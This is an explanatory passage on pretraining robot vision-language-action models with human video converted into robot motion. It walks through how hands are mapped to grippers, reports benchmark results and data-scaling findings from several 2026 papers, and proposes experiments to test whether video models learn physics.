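The software locates 21 points on each hand, using existing annotations or estimating the points itself. It then reduces the hand to a gripper with two jaws. One jaw is the tip of the thumb. The other is an imaginary fingertip, placed 70 percent according to the index finger and 30 percent according to the middle finger. If the index fingertip is 6 centimetres from the thumb and the middle fingertip is 8 centimetres away in the same direction, the imaginary fingertip is at

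0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 centimetres

The gripper opens to 6.6 centimetres, and its centre is halfway between the jaws. The software also smooths the movement. During training, Wang, Lin and colleagues slowed the clips by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people's hands move much faster than robots usually do.

Next, the software erases the person's arms and fills in the background. It searches for a place where a robot could stand and reach every position, works out the robot's joint angles, and draws it into the scene. Other programs discard clips with impossible joint angles, sudden jumps or actions that no longer match the original task.

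The software can do this for 15 types of robot, which is how 1,940 hours of video became 18,561. Fifteen versions of every hour would come to about 29,100 hours, so roughly a third apparently failed the checks. All 18,561 hours are versions of the original video, so they add no new human activity.

Extra versions do help, though. *HuRo* (2026) describes a similar conversion of kitchen videos, first for one robot and then for two, with the same number of training steps. Adding the second robot raised the task completion rate from 63.9 to 77.8 percent in unfamiliar conditions and from 86.1 to 91.7 percent in familiar ones. All four figures match whole numbers out of 36, so the test may have been small.

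Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the converted video by pretraining vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They pretrained one model only on robot data and another on equal parts of robot data and converted human video. They then trained both on the same simulated tasks, with separate training for the EBench tests.

| Simulated test | Robot data only | Half converted human video |
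|---|---|---|
| Tasks under the conditions used in practice | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| The same tasks with several random changes | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Objects absent from practice on that task | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| A different robot arm (UR5) | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Another robot arm (Franka) | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| EBench, precise tabletop tasks | 39.6% | 49.8% |

Both models trained on the same number of frames, so the human video replaced robot data rather than adding to it. Training used only about 19.2 million frames, less than one for every second of the 6,565 hours of robot data available, so neither model was short of data. The improvement probably came from the greater variety of objects and rooms in the human video, which would fit the large gain on unfamiliar objects.

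In a separate comparison, models pretrained only on human video and its converted versions scored at most 37.3 percent on the tasks with random changes, compared with 50.9 percent for robot data. However, *EgoStudy*, another 2026 paper on robot training, cites *HumanScale* (2026) as showing that carefully selected human demonstrations can outperform an equal amount of robot data. The systems and tests differ, so the better choice may depend on how well the human movements match what the robot has to do.

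The method also worked on real robots. For each of five tasks, the researchers collected 20 demonstrations with a remotely controlled robot and about seven minutes of video of a person handling objects in the same scene. Adding both kinds of converted video raised the success rate by 14 percentage points for putting blocks in a drawer and by 13 points for inserting a screw, with smaller gains on the other three tasks.

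### How much more human video helps

Robotics has a much worse data shortage than language modelling. *HumanScale* estimates that all public robot recordings total only about 20,000 hours, while a single collection of human video contains a million hours, most of it first-person. A developer would therefore want to know how quickly a robot improves with more human video.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video, using from 1 to 100 percent of about 1,850 filtered hours. They trained two kinds of model, one that predicts only movements and one that also predicts future video, and measured errors on robot recordings that the models hadn't seen.

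Using all of the human video instead of 1 percent of it reduced the error in predicted wrist position by about a fifth for both models on a real two-handed robot. On a simulated robot, the error fell by 14.6 percent for the first kind of model and 9.6 percent for the second. Predictions of finger positions and wrist rotation didn't improve consistently. The researchers suggest this is because human hands differ too much from robot hands and estimates of human finger positions are too inaccurate. Fingers often disappear behind the object they are holding, which must make those estimates less accurate.

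Many conversions of human hand motion into robot actions discard finger movements. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes reducing 22 finger-joint angles per hand to a single number for how far a gripper is open. That is enough for moving a cup, but a robot tying a knot needs the discarded information.

*EgoStudy* trained two models on different amounts of human video, then gave them further practice on simulated kitchen tasks. The first model's success rate was 38.3 percent with the least video and 43.8 percent with the most. The second model's rose from 39.6 to 45.4 percent. These gains amount to only 13 and 14 more successes in 240 trials, and either one alone could be due to chance. They are more believable because both models improved and the prediction errors also fell.

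The improvement is also slow. Each tenfold increase in human video reduced the error in wrist position by about a tenth of its starting value. If that continued, a million hours would still leave about half of the error the models had with 18 hours. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but it illustrates how much video further progress could require. Preparing the video better may be easier than collecting more. Yuan and colleagues also reduced the error by cutting recordings into complete actions and writing detailed captions. Because of these captions, the models learn partly from text, as in most robot training on human video.

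The company that developed DYNA-2, the robot system that Lorica describes, used a million hours of human video, hundreds of times as much as *EgoStudy* used. It also cut the time needed to make new recordings available for training from about 48 hours to under a minute. Lorica doesn't report how often the company's robots succeed, or how they would do without the human video. If the company published success rates for models trained on 1,000, 30,000 and a million hours of video, with the same robot data each time, others could see whether the gains continue.

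### Telling physics from appearance

A robot can be useful without understanding physics. If it has seen enough kitchens, it may be able to clear most tables by copying what usually happens. Whether it understands physics matters when something unusual happens, such as an empty-looking box turning out to be full of books. It also matters for the claim that video teaches models about the world in a way that text can't.

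*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators have learned patterns that usually agree with physics but don't enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether watching can ever be enough or a model has to act. Better tests could help answer this by changing the physics while keeping the appearance the same.

One test of physical prediction would use two identical boxes, one empty and one full. A model would watch a person give each box the same push on a smooth surface, then predict what a push twice as hard would do. Without friction, doubling the force doubles the acceleration, so a box that first accelerated at 2 metres per second squared should accelerate at 4, and one that accelerated at 0.5 should accelerate at 1. A model that had only learned how boxes usually move would predict much the same motion for both.

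Gravity allows a similar test. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres takes about half a second to land on Earth and 1.24 seconds on the Moon. Researchers could simulate a fall under the Moon's gravity in an ordinary-looking room, show a model the first few frames and have it continue the video. The ball would keep falling at the Moon's slower rate if the model had inferred the acceleration from those frames, but would probably start falling as it does on Earth if the model was imitating familiar videos. The model should receive no written prompt. It should predict distances and times that a computer can check, because people are easily fooled by a smooth clip.

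A separate experiment would show how much video reduces a robot's need for practice. A developer could train V-JEPA 2's encoder on still images only, 10,000 hours of video or a million hours of video, then train the planner on 6, 62 or 620 hours of recorded robot practice. All nine systems would attempt the same tasks with unfamiliar objects, including some that are heavier or lighter than they look. If a robot with a million hours of video and 6 hours of practice matched one with no video and 620 hours of practice, video would have replaced about 99 percent of the practice. If the two did equally well with ordinary objects but the one with less practice kept dropping the unexpectedly heavy ones, video would have taught it how objects look when they move, but it would still need practice to learn how much they weigh.
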